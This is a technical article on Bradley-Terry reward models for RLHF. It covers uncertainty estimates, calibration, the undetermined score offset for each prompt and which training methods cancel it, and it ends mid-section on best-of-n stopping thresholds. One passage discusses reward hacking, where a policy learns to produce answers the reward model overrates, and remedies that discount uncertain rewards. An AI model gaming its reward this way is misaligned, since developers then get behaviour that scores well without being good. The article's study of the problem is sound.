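# Pointwise and pairwise Bradley-Terry reward models: undetermined scores and uncertainty estimates

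## What is a reward model, and how do comparisons train it?

A reward model predicts how good people would find an answer to a prompt. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the part that outputs words with a part that outputs a single number, the score. They use the score to train chatbots and to pick the best of several draft answers. Most of the training data consists of comparisons, in which a person, or another language model standing in for a person, chose the better of two answers. Comparisons are good evidence of how answers rank but much weaker evidence of how good any one answer is, which limits what an error bar on the score can mean.

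### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning scores what a system does and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how helpful an answer is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model of human judgements instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known recipe for language models, which used a team of 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model (the "policy") to earn high scores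 from the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at this stage. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as now just one part of what follows a language model's initial training, alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. RLHF is used for tone, style and other preferences that are hard for a program to check.

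### Why people compare answers instead of rating them

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled learning from human comparisons up to deep learning, using simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people two short video clips and asked which was better, instead of asking for marks out of five. They found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted. A contractor needed three to five seconds for the average query.

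One drawback of marks is that each rater uses the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measured these differences in expert aesthetic judgements. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average mark ranged from 2.30 for the harshest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme marks (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs, against 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave marks. This gain is modest, and annotators also differed in how they compared, as some never declared a tie while others did so for up to a quarter of the pairs. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) likewise found comparisons quicker and more consistent than ratings, in a study with eight participants. Judging aesthetics and captions differs from judging chatbot answers, so this evidence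 applies only by analogy, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reaches the same view from a wider literature.

Comparisons also lose information. A person who thinks both answers are terrible and a person who thinks both are excellent may record the same preference. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some teams ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but then reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

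### From a choice to a score

To turn wins and losses into scores, researchers mostly rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a positive strength and sets the chance that one beats another to its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e^r, the chance depends only on the difference between the two values of r. For a prompt x and two answers y1 and y2 this gives

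P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0. The margin is the quantity inside the brackets, the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Inverting the formula gives the margin as log(q/(1 − q)), the logit of the probability q. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

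*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one derivation of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability comes from differences between annotators. Suppose every answer has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. Each annotator's choice is then deterministic. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is Louis Thurstone's older model, which has a slightly different curve. The Bradley-Terry formula is therefore an assumption about how people disagree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defends it on practical grounds, as a local approximation to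 a complex process that yields a simple training objective.

That objective is a loss, a penalty that training tries to make small on average over all the recorded comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

If a reward model gives one answer a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, the margin is 1. Sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the first answer. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, using the natural logarithm. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in proportion to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

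One might expect this to drive the two scores apart without end. Disagreement among annotators stops it. Suppose 100 people judge the pair and 73 of them choose the first answer. With a margin of 1 the average loss is 0.58. Stretching the margin to 3 makes the 73 agreeing judgements cheaper, but each of the 27 dissenters now costs 3.05, and the average rises to 0.86. With a margin of 0 it is 0.69. The lowest average lies where the sigmoid of the margin equals the share of people who chose the first answer, so a well-fitted margin encodes a rate of agreement. (Scores of 11 and 10 would fit just as well as 1 and 0.)

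In practice nobody collects 100 judgements for every pair. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which applied the same formula to 130 language models and 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 for each model. In a typical training set for a reward model, each answer appears in only one comparison. A single win or loss is almost useless for estimating a score, so the neural network has to rely on features that the answer shares with others in the data. How far to trust a prediction therefore depends a good deal on whether the training data included similar answers.

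### Pointwise and pairwise models

The reward models described so far are pointwise, meaning that they take a prompt and one answer and output one score, r(x, y). To compare two answers, the user scores each one and subtracts one score from the other. A pairwise model takes a prompt and two answers and outputs one number, p(x, y1, y2), for how strongly the first answer is preferred. The sigmoid of that number is the predicted probability that the first answer is preferred. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation.

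Papers use these terms inconsistently. Xu and colleagues call the pairwise kind a "preference model", while Lambert uses that name for the pointwise kind. "Pairwise" also very often describes the training data, which is pairwise for both kinds of model. Here "preference model" means a pairwise model, and "pairwise" on its own describes the model's input.

Pointwise and pairwise models are also trained with the same loss. Both are binary classifiers that learn to predict which of two answers won, and their loss for each comparison is −log sigmoid(logit), where the logit is the number the model assigns to the winner beating the loser. A pairwise model outputs the logit directly. For a pointwise model, *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the training as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, on reward differences. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement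 Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers mostly train reward models as classifiers between a chosen and a rejected answer, but then use them in reinforcement learning to return a scalar for each piece of text. In a pointwise model, the loss depends on that scalar only through its difference from the other answer's scalar.

### Two reasons for a prediction of 0.5

A reward model might predict a preference probability of exactly 0.5 for two very different pairs of answers. The first pair replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer is brisk and the other warm, and the training data contained hundreds of similar pairs on which annotators were evenly divided. The second pair consists of two proofs in a branch of mathematics absent from the training data, so the model has no basis for preferring either, though one may be plainly wrong.

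The first pair shows aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real disagreement or noise in the judgements. A thousand more labels would only confirm the even split. The second pair shows epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Ten labels from mathematicians might move the prediction to 0.95. Aleatoric uncertainty is easy to measure if several people judge each pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets of this kind, with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each, and estimates the uncertainty from the share of votes. Epistemic uncertainty doesn't show up in the labels this way, so researchers have to estimate it from the behaviour of models.

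The most common tool is an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task with different random seeds or data samples. Researchers treat disagreement among the models as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, gives the standard way to split the total uncertainty into two parts. The label is 1 if the first answer wins and 0 if it loses, and each model predicts a probability q that the first answer wins. The variance of the label is then the variance of q across the models (the epistemic part) plus the average of q(1 − q) (the aleatoric part). If every model predicts 0.5 for the brisk and the warm answer, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half the models predict 0.9 for the two proofs and the other half predict 0.1, the total variance is again 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric.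 The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a fixed score and that all the randomness lies in the annotator's choice. *RewardUQ* infers that, under this assumption, any uncertainty about the score is epistemic. Some researchers reject the fixed score and let it vary too, with a mean and a variance for each answer.

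### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed win rates. Among all the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.7, for example, the first answer should win about 70% of the time. Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed win rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. If one bin has 600 pairs with an average prediction of 0.7 and a win rate of 0.6, and another has 400 pairs with an average prediction of 0.9 and a win rate of 0.85, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

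A reward model can be well calibrated but uninformative. Since either answer in a pair may be listed first, a model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet its output gives no information about which answer is better. Calibration is also measured over many pairs, so it cannot show whether a particular 0.5 reflects a split among annotators or a lack of data.

### What people do with uncertainty estimates

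The most common worry in RLHF is reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce more and more answers that the reward model overrates. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards, or to drop those examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards for both epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement within an ensemble, and aleatoric uncertainty, measured by disagreement among annotators. The method assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by a function of the uncertainty, which is a strong assumption because the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake.

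Uncertainty can also help decide which pairs to label. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which its members disagreed most about the winner. They called this a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. Only epistemic uncertainty is a good reason to collect another label, because more labels won't settle a pair that splits annotators evenly.

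The same reasoning applies to the more recent idea of passing hard cases to a stronger judge. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can identify better content regardless of style, a leading reward model of the time picked the better answer 46.6% of the time, which is below chance, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 78.9% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before each verdict, so it is far too slow to judge every pair during training. Xu and colleagues therefore use a faster reward model for pairs on which its epistemic uncertainty is low and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1. They ignore aleatoric uncertainty when routing because a better judge may not help much where people's preferences differ.

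Each of these methods requires an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, but that uncertainty could be about several quantities. Christiano and colleagues measured disagreement about which of two clips would win. Penalizing the reward for one answer seems to require an error bar on that answer's score. The margin between two scores could also have an error bar. These three uncertainties need not rise and fall together, so evaluating a method's uncertainty estimates first requires specifying which quantity they are about.

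## Why do comparisons leave the scores undetermined?

An error bar on a single score makes sense only if data could, in principle, determine that score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no number of comparisons can determine it, because comparisons give information only about the differences between scores.

### One free number for every prompt

Take any pointwise model r(x, y) and add an amount s(x), the offset, which may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. For two answers to the same prompt the new margin is

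(r(x, y1) + s(x)) − (r(x, y2) + s(x)) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

The loss depends on the scores only through margins, so both models give the same likelihood to every possible data set.

Comparisons determine scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt, because both answers in a comparison normally belong to the same prompt. The literature usually just says "up to an additive constant", which is easy to misread as one constant overall. Suppose a model gives two haiku scores of 2 and 1, and gives two answers to a tax question 5 and 3. Subtracting 4 from the tax scores alone turns them into 1 and −1. The model fits the comparisons exactly as well as before, but the better tax answer, which used to outscore both haiku, now ties with the worse one. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on about 33,000 prompts, which leaves at least 33,000 constants undetermined. Xu and colleagues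 point out that even infinite data would not guarantee which of the equivalent models training returns.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of such cases. It treats a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what a learner would observe with unlimited data. The invariance partition of f groups together the reward functions that produce the same observations. Even with unlimited data, a learner can identify only the group that contains the true reward function. For comparisons within prompts, the group that contains r consists of all functions r(x, y) + s(x), where the offset s(x) depends only on the prompt. Anything computed from the output of f is the same for every function in the group, so a different loss or statistical method can't recover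 the offset from the same comparisons.

Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity tolerable for a given application if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result. By this definition, the ambiguity is tolerable when an application uses the margin between two scores, but not when it uses a single score.

The offset is also a special case of potential shaping, an older idea from reinforcement learning. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ discounts later rewards. If a chatbot's whole answer counts as one action, the prompt x is the starting state and Φ is zero at the end, so the added term is −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt. When people can compare sequences of actions with different starting states, Φ must have the same value at all of those states, so only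 one constant remains free. People rarely compare chatbot answers to different prompts, so each prompt keeps its own constant.

### Comparisons as a graph

A prompt can have more than one free offset. The comparisons form a graph in which each answer is a node and an edge joins any two answers that someone compared. A connected component consists of all the nodes that can be reached from one another along edges, and each component has its own free offset. If two sets of scores imply the same margin on every edge, the second set must exceed the first by the same amount at both ends of each edge, and therefore throughout the component. This amount can vary between components because no edges connect them.

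Suppose annotators compare four answers to one prompt only as (a, b) and (c, d), and 73% prefer a to b and 73% prefer c to d. Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for a, b, c and d fit these judgements, and so do scores of 1, 0, 11 and 10. Because a separate constant can be added to the scores in each pair, the data don't show whether a is better than c. Comparing b with c would link the pairs and leave only one free constant, added to all four scores. A full ranking, of the kind Ouyang and colleagues collected, links all the answers at once.

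Each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so N answers form N/2 separate pairs. The data then determine N/2 score margins, one within each pair, but leave N/2 offsets free. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. This is partly because the comparisons must link all the answers into one connected graph. A random graph of 1,000 answers usually stays in several pieces until it has about 3,500 comparisons, while typical reward-model data would supply 500.

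### Flat directions in the Fisher information

The Fisher information measures how well data determine a set of parameters, using the curvature of the loss around the best fit. The data determine a parameter well if the loss rises steeply when that parameter changes, and not at all if the loss stays flat.

For one comparison between answers i and j, the curvature with respect to the margin is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability that i wins. Write e_i for the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The Fisher information matrix for all the comparisons is

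I = Σ q(1 − q)(e_i − e_j)(e_i − e_j)^T.

Now let the scores move in a direction v, where v_i is the change in the score of answer i. The curvature in that direction is

v^T I v = Σ q(1 − q)(v_i − v_j)².

For finite scores, q(1 − q) is always positive, so the sum is zero only if v_i = v_j for every compared pair. Such a direction v adds the same amount to every score within each component, so these directions are the free offsets from the graph.

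If 100 people judge a single pair and q is 0.73, the curvature is 19.7 in the direction that raises one score alone, and 0 in the direction that raises both by the same amount. With 10,000 judgements, the curvature in the first direction grows to 1,970, but in the second it is still 0. The standard error of the margin falls from 0.23 to 0.023. Neither score has its own standard error, because the usual formula inverts the curvature matrix, which has no inverse when the curvature in some direction is 0. Statisticians solve this by adding a constraint on the scores, but the resulting standard errors depend on the constraint.

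A graph can also be connected only weakly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines a "connectivity degree" and proves a bound on the error in the margins that is inversely proportional to this degree. For a fixed list of answers to one prompt, with scores that sum to zero, the degree is the number of answers times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian. This matrix has the same form as the Fisher information, with the frequency of each comparison in place of q(1 − q). If annotators compare four answers equally often in all six possible pairs, the degree is 2.67. If they compare them only in a chain (a with b, b with c, c with d), it is 0.78, and the error bound is 3.4 times as large. If they compare only a with b and c with d, the degree is zero.

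More generally, when the connectivity degree is low, two models can nearly agree on the training comparisons but differ widely on the test comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and tested them all on one of those sets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
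| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

Accuracy was higher for SHP than for the two safety-focused data sets despite SHP's smaller margins, which fits the theory. But connectivity and accuracy are only loosely related, since PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity but not the lowest accuracy. The comparison also covers only four data sets.

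### Why the scale is fixed but the level is not

Comparisons determine how far apart two scores should be, but not the scores themselves. If scores of 1 and 0 become 2 and 0, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the higher-scored answer rises from 73% to 88%, and enough judgements would show which figure is right. If they become 11 and 10, the prediction stays at 73%. A margin of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 on any prompt, but a single score has no fixed meaning, so a score of 0 doesn't indicate an answer of neutral quality.

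The scale of the scores comes from an assumption about noise. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, the difference between an annotator's two personal biases follows the standard logistic distribution, which has a fixed spread. If the spread were b times as large, the preference probability would be the sigmoid of the margin divided by b, and comparisons would determine only that ratio. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale by setting b to 1. If a model also learns the amount of noise for each answer, the scale of its scores can be undetermined as well as their level.

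Even with b set to 1, the scale of the scores depends on disagreement among annotators. If they all prefer the same answer, a larger margin between the two scores always fits the data better, so no finite margin is best. Most pairs have only one label, so if each answer had its own independent score, the scores in those pairs would keep moving apart throughout training. In practice, a neural network limits the margins because it has to fit many similar pairs with conflicting labels. Developers also limit them by penalizing large weights or stopping training early. More judgements of the same pair would help determine the scale but not the offset.

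### What sets the offset in a trained network

Training always returns particular scores, so the training procedure must select an offset. If each score is a separate number in a table, a step of plain gradient descent on one comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. The average score in each component therefore stays at its initial value however long training lasts. A penalty on the squared scores moves this average toward zero, because the sum of squares is smallest at that offset. Even a tiny penalty eventually moves scores of 11 and 10 to about 0.5 and −0.5. If training stops early, their average ends up somewhere between 10.5 and zero.

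In a neural network the two scores depend on the same parameters, so the increase and the decrease no longer cancel. For a small training step, the change in the sum of the two scores is proportional to

(1 − q)(|g_w|² − |g_l|²),

where q is the probability the model gave to the actual winner, and g_w and g_l are the gradients of the winner's and the loser's scores with respect to the parameters. The sum rises if the winner's score is the more sensitive of the two to the parameters, and falls if the loser's is. This sensitivity is not a measure of how good either answer is. Training on other prompts shifts the sum too, through features that the prompts share, so the offset also depends on the mix of prompts and on when training stops. Many networks also add a learned constant to every score in the last layer. The constant cancels out of every margin, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its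 initial value unless a penalty on the weights shrinks it.

Sharing parameters may appear to solve the problem, because a network can't add an arbitrary amount to the scores for each prompt. Consider a model that gives an answer half a point for each correct step. Two answers to an easy prompt have 2 and 4 correct steps, and two answers to a hard prompt have 10 and 12, so the scores are 1 and 2 for the easy prompt and 5 and 6 for the hard one. The model has only one parameter, the weight of 0.5, and comparisons determine it. A second model counts correct steps relative to the average for the prompt, which gives −0.5 and 0.5 for both prompts. Every margin is the same in the two models, so no set of comparisons within prompts could favour either. Yet in the first model both answers to the hard prompt outscore both answers to the easy one, and in the second model they don't. Whoever chose the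 feature settled the levels before collecting any data. (In their analysis of linear models, Pukdee and colleagues adopt the second convention, by assuming that the features average zero for each prompt.)

Because a reward model shares parameters across prompts, it can learn from one prompt that correct steps matter and use this to predict a margin for another. A developer can test the predicted margin on new comparisons, but no comparison within a prompt can test a predicted level. The algebra shows which factors can move the offset, but finding how much each contributes in a large reward model would take measurements across many training runs.

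### What a neural network recovers as data grow

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true scores up to an additive constant. They first show that the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons n grows. From this they derive a bound on the error in the margin,

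|(r(1) − r(2)) − (r̂(1) − r̂(2))|,

where r is the true score and r̂ the learned one. The bound is looser for one-sided pairs, because near probabilities of 0 and 1 a small error in the probability means a large error in the logit.

Their set-up allows annotators to compare answers to different prompts, and such comparisons can determine all the scores up to a single added constant. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the theorem bounds only the score differences between those answers, and a different constant may still be added to the scores for each prompt.

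Sun and colleagues set out the proof's assumptions in the longer version. They assume that a known, fixed function turns each prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, called an embedding, and that the true score varies smoothly with these numbers. They also assume that annotators' judgements follow the Bradley-Terry model and that few of the compared pairs have preference probabilities close to 0 or 1. The network must have bounded weights, most of them zero, and training must bring the loss close to its lowest possible value. Developers often train the whole language model instead of a small network on a fixed embedding, so the theorem describes a simplified version of what they do.

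The guaranteed rate of convergence is also extremely slow. Apart from logarithms and constants, the bound on the squared error in the probabilities shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)),

where β measures how smooth the true score is and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare near-certain preferences are. With β = 2, α = 1 and an embedding of 2,000 numbers, the exponent is −4/2004, and halving the bound on the squared error would take 2^501 times as many comparisons. Real preferences probably depend on far fewer than 2,000 separate directions, so networks may learn much faster than this worst case. The theorem still says little about how accurate the margins are after 100,000 comparisons.

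### When the Bradley-Terry model is false

Human preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, so Pukdee and colleagues start from the recorded winners and losers and ask when any set of scores could reproduce their preference probabilities. Such scores exist exactly when the odds of y beating y′ equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h. The score is then log h plus any offset, and score margins must add up. If a beats b by 1 and b beats c by 1, then a must beat c by 2, which means a wins 88% of the time.

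A developer can guarantee this condition by drawing the winner from a source of good answers and, independently, the loser from a source of bad ones. Editing a bad answer to produce the good one breaks the independence, which Pukdee and colleagues treat as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that even if no scores fit the true preferences, minimizing the loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and average it over pairs, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

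This weighting can change the result a great deal. Suppose that 73% of people prefer a to b, 73% prefer b to c, and 73% prefer c to a. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the closest Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If only 10% of the comparisons are between a and c, and the other two pairs make up 45% each, the margins between a and b and between b and c are each about 0.52. The model then predicts that a beats c 74% of the time, although only 27% of people prefer a to c. The data still determine the margins, but even with the same preferences, the margins now depend on how often the developer chose to show each pair. The offset is still undetermined.

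Pukdee and colleagues tested their result on 16 synthetic items. They trained networks on two kinds of preferences: some followed the Bradley-Terry model, and others departed from it but had the same closest Bradley-Terry model. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the scores, measured against that closest model, fell from 0.24 to 0.10 when the preferences followed Bradley-Terry and from 0.25 to 0.07 when they didn't. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed Bradley-Terry, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they didn't.

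These networks came close to the target scores themselves, not just to the margins, because of their design. They computed each score as the cosine similarity between a prompt and an answer, and the same 16 items served as both prompts and answers. Every item therefore scored exactly 1 as an answer to itself, which ruled out an offset.

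## Which uses of a reward model depend on the offset?

The offset can affect uses of a reward model that compare a score with a fixed number or with a score from another prompt, but not uses that depend only on margins within a prompt.

### Choosing between answers to the same prompt

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Adding 5 to all n scores doesn't change which is highest, so the offset doesn't affect the choice. It doesn't affect model routing either, which sends each prompt to whichever of several language models should answer it best. The router predicts the score that each model would earn and compares the predictions for one prompt at a time, so every prediction it compares includes the same offset.

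Comparing two language models by their average scores is safe only if both answered the same prompts, because then each prompt's offset enters both averages equally. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how reward models select answers across prompts, assigned five language models to different mixes of prompts in 20 ways. The ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 cases, depending on the reward model. Some of these changes may reflect real differences in how well the language models handle each mix.

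### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

RLHF usually maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over prompts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding s(x) to the scores raises the objective by the average of s(x) over the training prompts. The policy chooses answers but not prompts, so this amount is the same for every policy and can't affect which one is best.

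The formula for the best policy shows the same cancellation:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The offset multiplies the numerator and every term of Z(x) by exp(s(x)/β), so it cancels. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 50% each, their scores are 2 and 1, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy then gives the first answer a probability of 88%. Subtracting 3 from both scores leaves this at 88%, whereas doubling both scores raises it to 98%.

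### Advantages within a group of answers

Policy-gradient methods move the policy towards this optimum in small steps. They sample an answer and compute its advantage, which is its score minus a baseline. They then change the policy's parameters in proportion to the advantage, making the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The other answers to the same prompt can supply the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applies to language models and credits to earlier work by Kool and colleagues, samples K answers to a prompt. It subtracts from each answer's score the average score of the other K − 1:

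A_i = r(x, y_i) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r(x, y_j).

The sum has K − 1 terms, so r(x, y_i) equals the average of K − 1 copies of itself. Pairing each copy with one of the other scores gives

A_i = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (r(x, y_i) − r(x, y_j)).

The advantage is therefore the answer's average margin over the other answers, and the offset cancels in each margin. If three answers have scores of 4, 2 and 0, the first has margins of 2 and 4 and an advantage of 3. The other two have advantages of 0 and −3. Xu and colleagues point out that a pairwise model can supply these margins directly.

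In the version of RLOO in *Aligning to What?* (2025), the reward includes the KL penalty for each answer. This penalty differs between answers, so it affects the advantages, but the offset still cancels. (A penalty for uncertain rewards can also differ between answers.)

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average score of the whole group, including the answer's own score, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a robotics paper, sets out this calculation. Including the answer's own score only multiplies the RLOO advantage by (K − 1)/K. The offset still cancels after the division, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the standard deviation. Dividing matters more because it also removes the scale of the scores, which comparisons do determine. With two answers, GRPO gives advantages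 of almost exactly 1 and −1 whether the margin is 0.1, where a predicted 52% of judges prefer the first answer, or 5, where a predicted 99% do.

PPO, the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the expected score. The critic has to learn each prompt's offset, so the offset cancels only to the extent that the critic's predictions are accurate. RLOO has no critic, so it avoids this problem and, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, also needs less memory.

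### An example with two prompts

Suppose prompt A has two answers with scores of 2 and 1, and prompt B has two with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting 3 from both of A's scores gives a reward model that fits the comparisons equally well.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shifted score | −1 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| RLOO advantage, original and shifted | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
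| Advantage over the batch mean, original | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Advantage over the batch mean, shifted | −0.25 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Best-of-two sampling picks A1 and B1 with either set of scores. A filter that accepts scores above 0 accepts A1, A2 and B1 with the original scores, but rejects both answers to A after the shift. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring of the four answers as training data gets both answers to A with the original scores and both answers to B with the shifted ones.

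Some training methods use one baseline, such as the mean score, for a whole batch of prompts. The mean of the four scores is 0.75 originally and −0.75 after the shift. Both of A's answers originally score above the mean, so a training step pushes the probability of each one up, including the worse one. After the shift, both score below the mean, and the step pushes the probability of each one down, including the better one.

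### Why a poor baseline adds noise but not bias

These errors cancel on average. A policy-gradient step multiplies the advantage by ∇log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled answer more likely. If the baseline b is fixed independently of the sampled answers, its expected contribution to the gradient is

E[b ∇log π(y|x)] = b Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = b ∇1 = 0.

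The middle step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The same argument applies to s(x), which depends only on the prompt, so neither the baseline nor the offset affects the expected gradient. Lambert gives this as the reason RLOO leaves an answer's own score out of that answer's baseline. A batch mean includes the answer's own score, which multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N in a batch of N independently sampled answers, whatever the offsets are.

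But the variance of the gradient does depend on the offset. Suppose the policy can give only answers A1 and A2 to prompt A, each with probability 50%, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of A1. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for A1 and −0.5 for A2. If the baseline is fixed in advance at 0.75, one sampled answer gives these gradients.

| Scores of A1 and A2 | Gradient if A1 is sampled | Gradient if A2 is sampled | Mean | Standard deviation |
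|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.625 | −0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| −1 and −2 | −0.875 | 1.375 | 0.25 | 1.125 |

The shift triples the standard deviation, so estimating the gradient with the same precision takes nine times as many samples. If the baseline were A's own average score (1.5 before the shift, −1.5 after), both answers would give a gradient of 0.25, so the estimate would have no noise.

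*Back to Basics* reports that the RLOO baseline works much better than a moving average of past rewards, though it requires sampling more answers during training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead remove part of the offset before training the policy, by learning an offset for the prompt template and subtracting it.

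The proof covers only the subtraction of a baseline. If a method also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, the offsets affect the expected size of each step. Offsets that vary widely between prompts inflate the standard deviation, so the margins within each prompt have less effect on the update.

### Thresholds that move with the prompt

Errors from a threshold don't average out in this way. If an offset puts all the answers to a prompt below the threshold, the filter rejects them all, however many the language model writes.

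Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, faced this problem when they tried to save computing time by stopping best-of-n sampling as soon as a good enough answer appeared. They found that the median score varied so much across 100 prompts that no single threshold was adequate. In their framework each further answer costs c, and the best threshold τ for a prompt satisfies

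E[max(0, r − τ)] = c.

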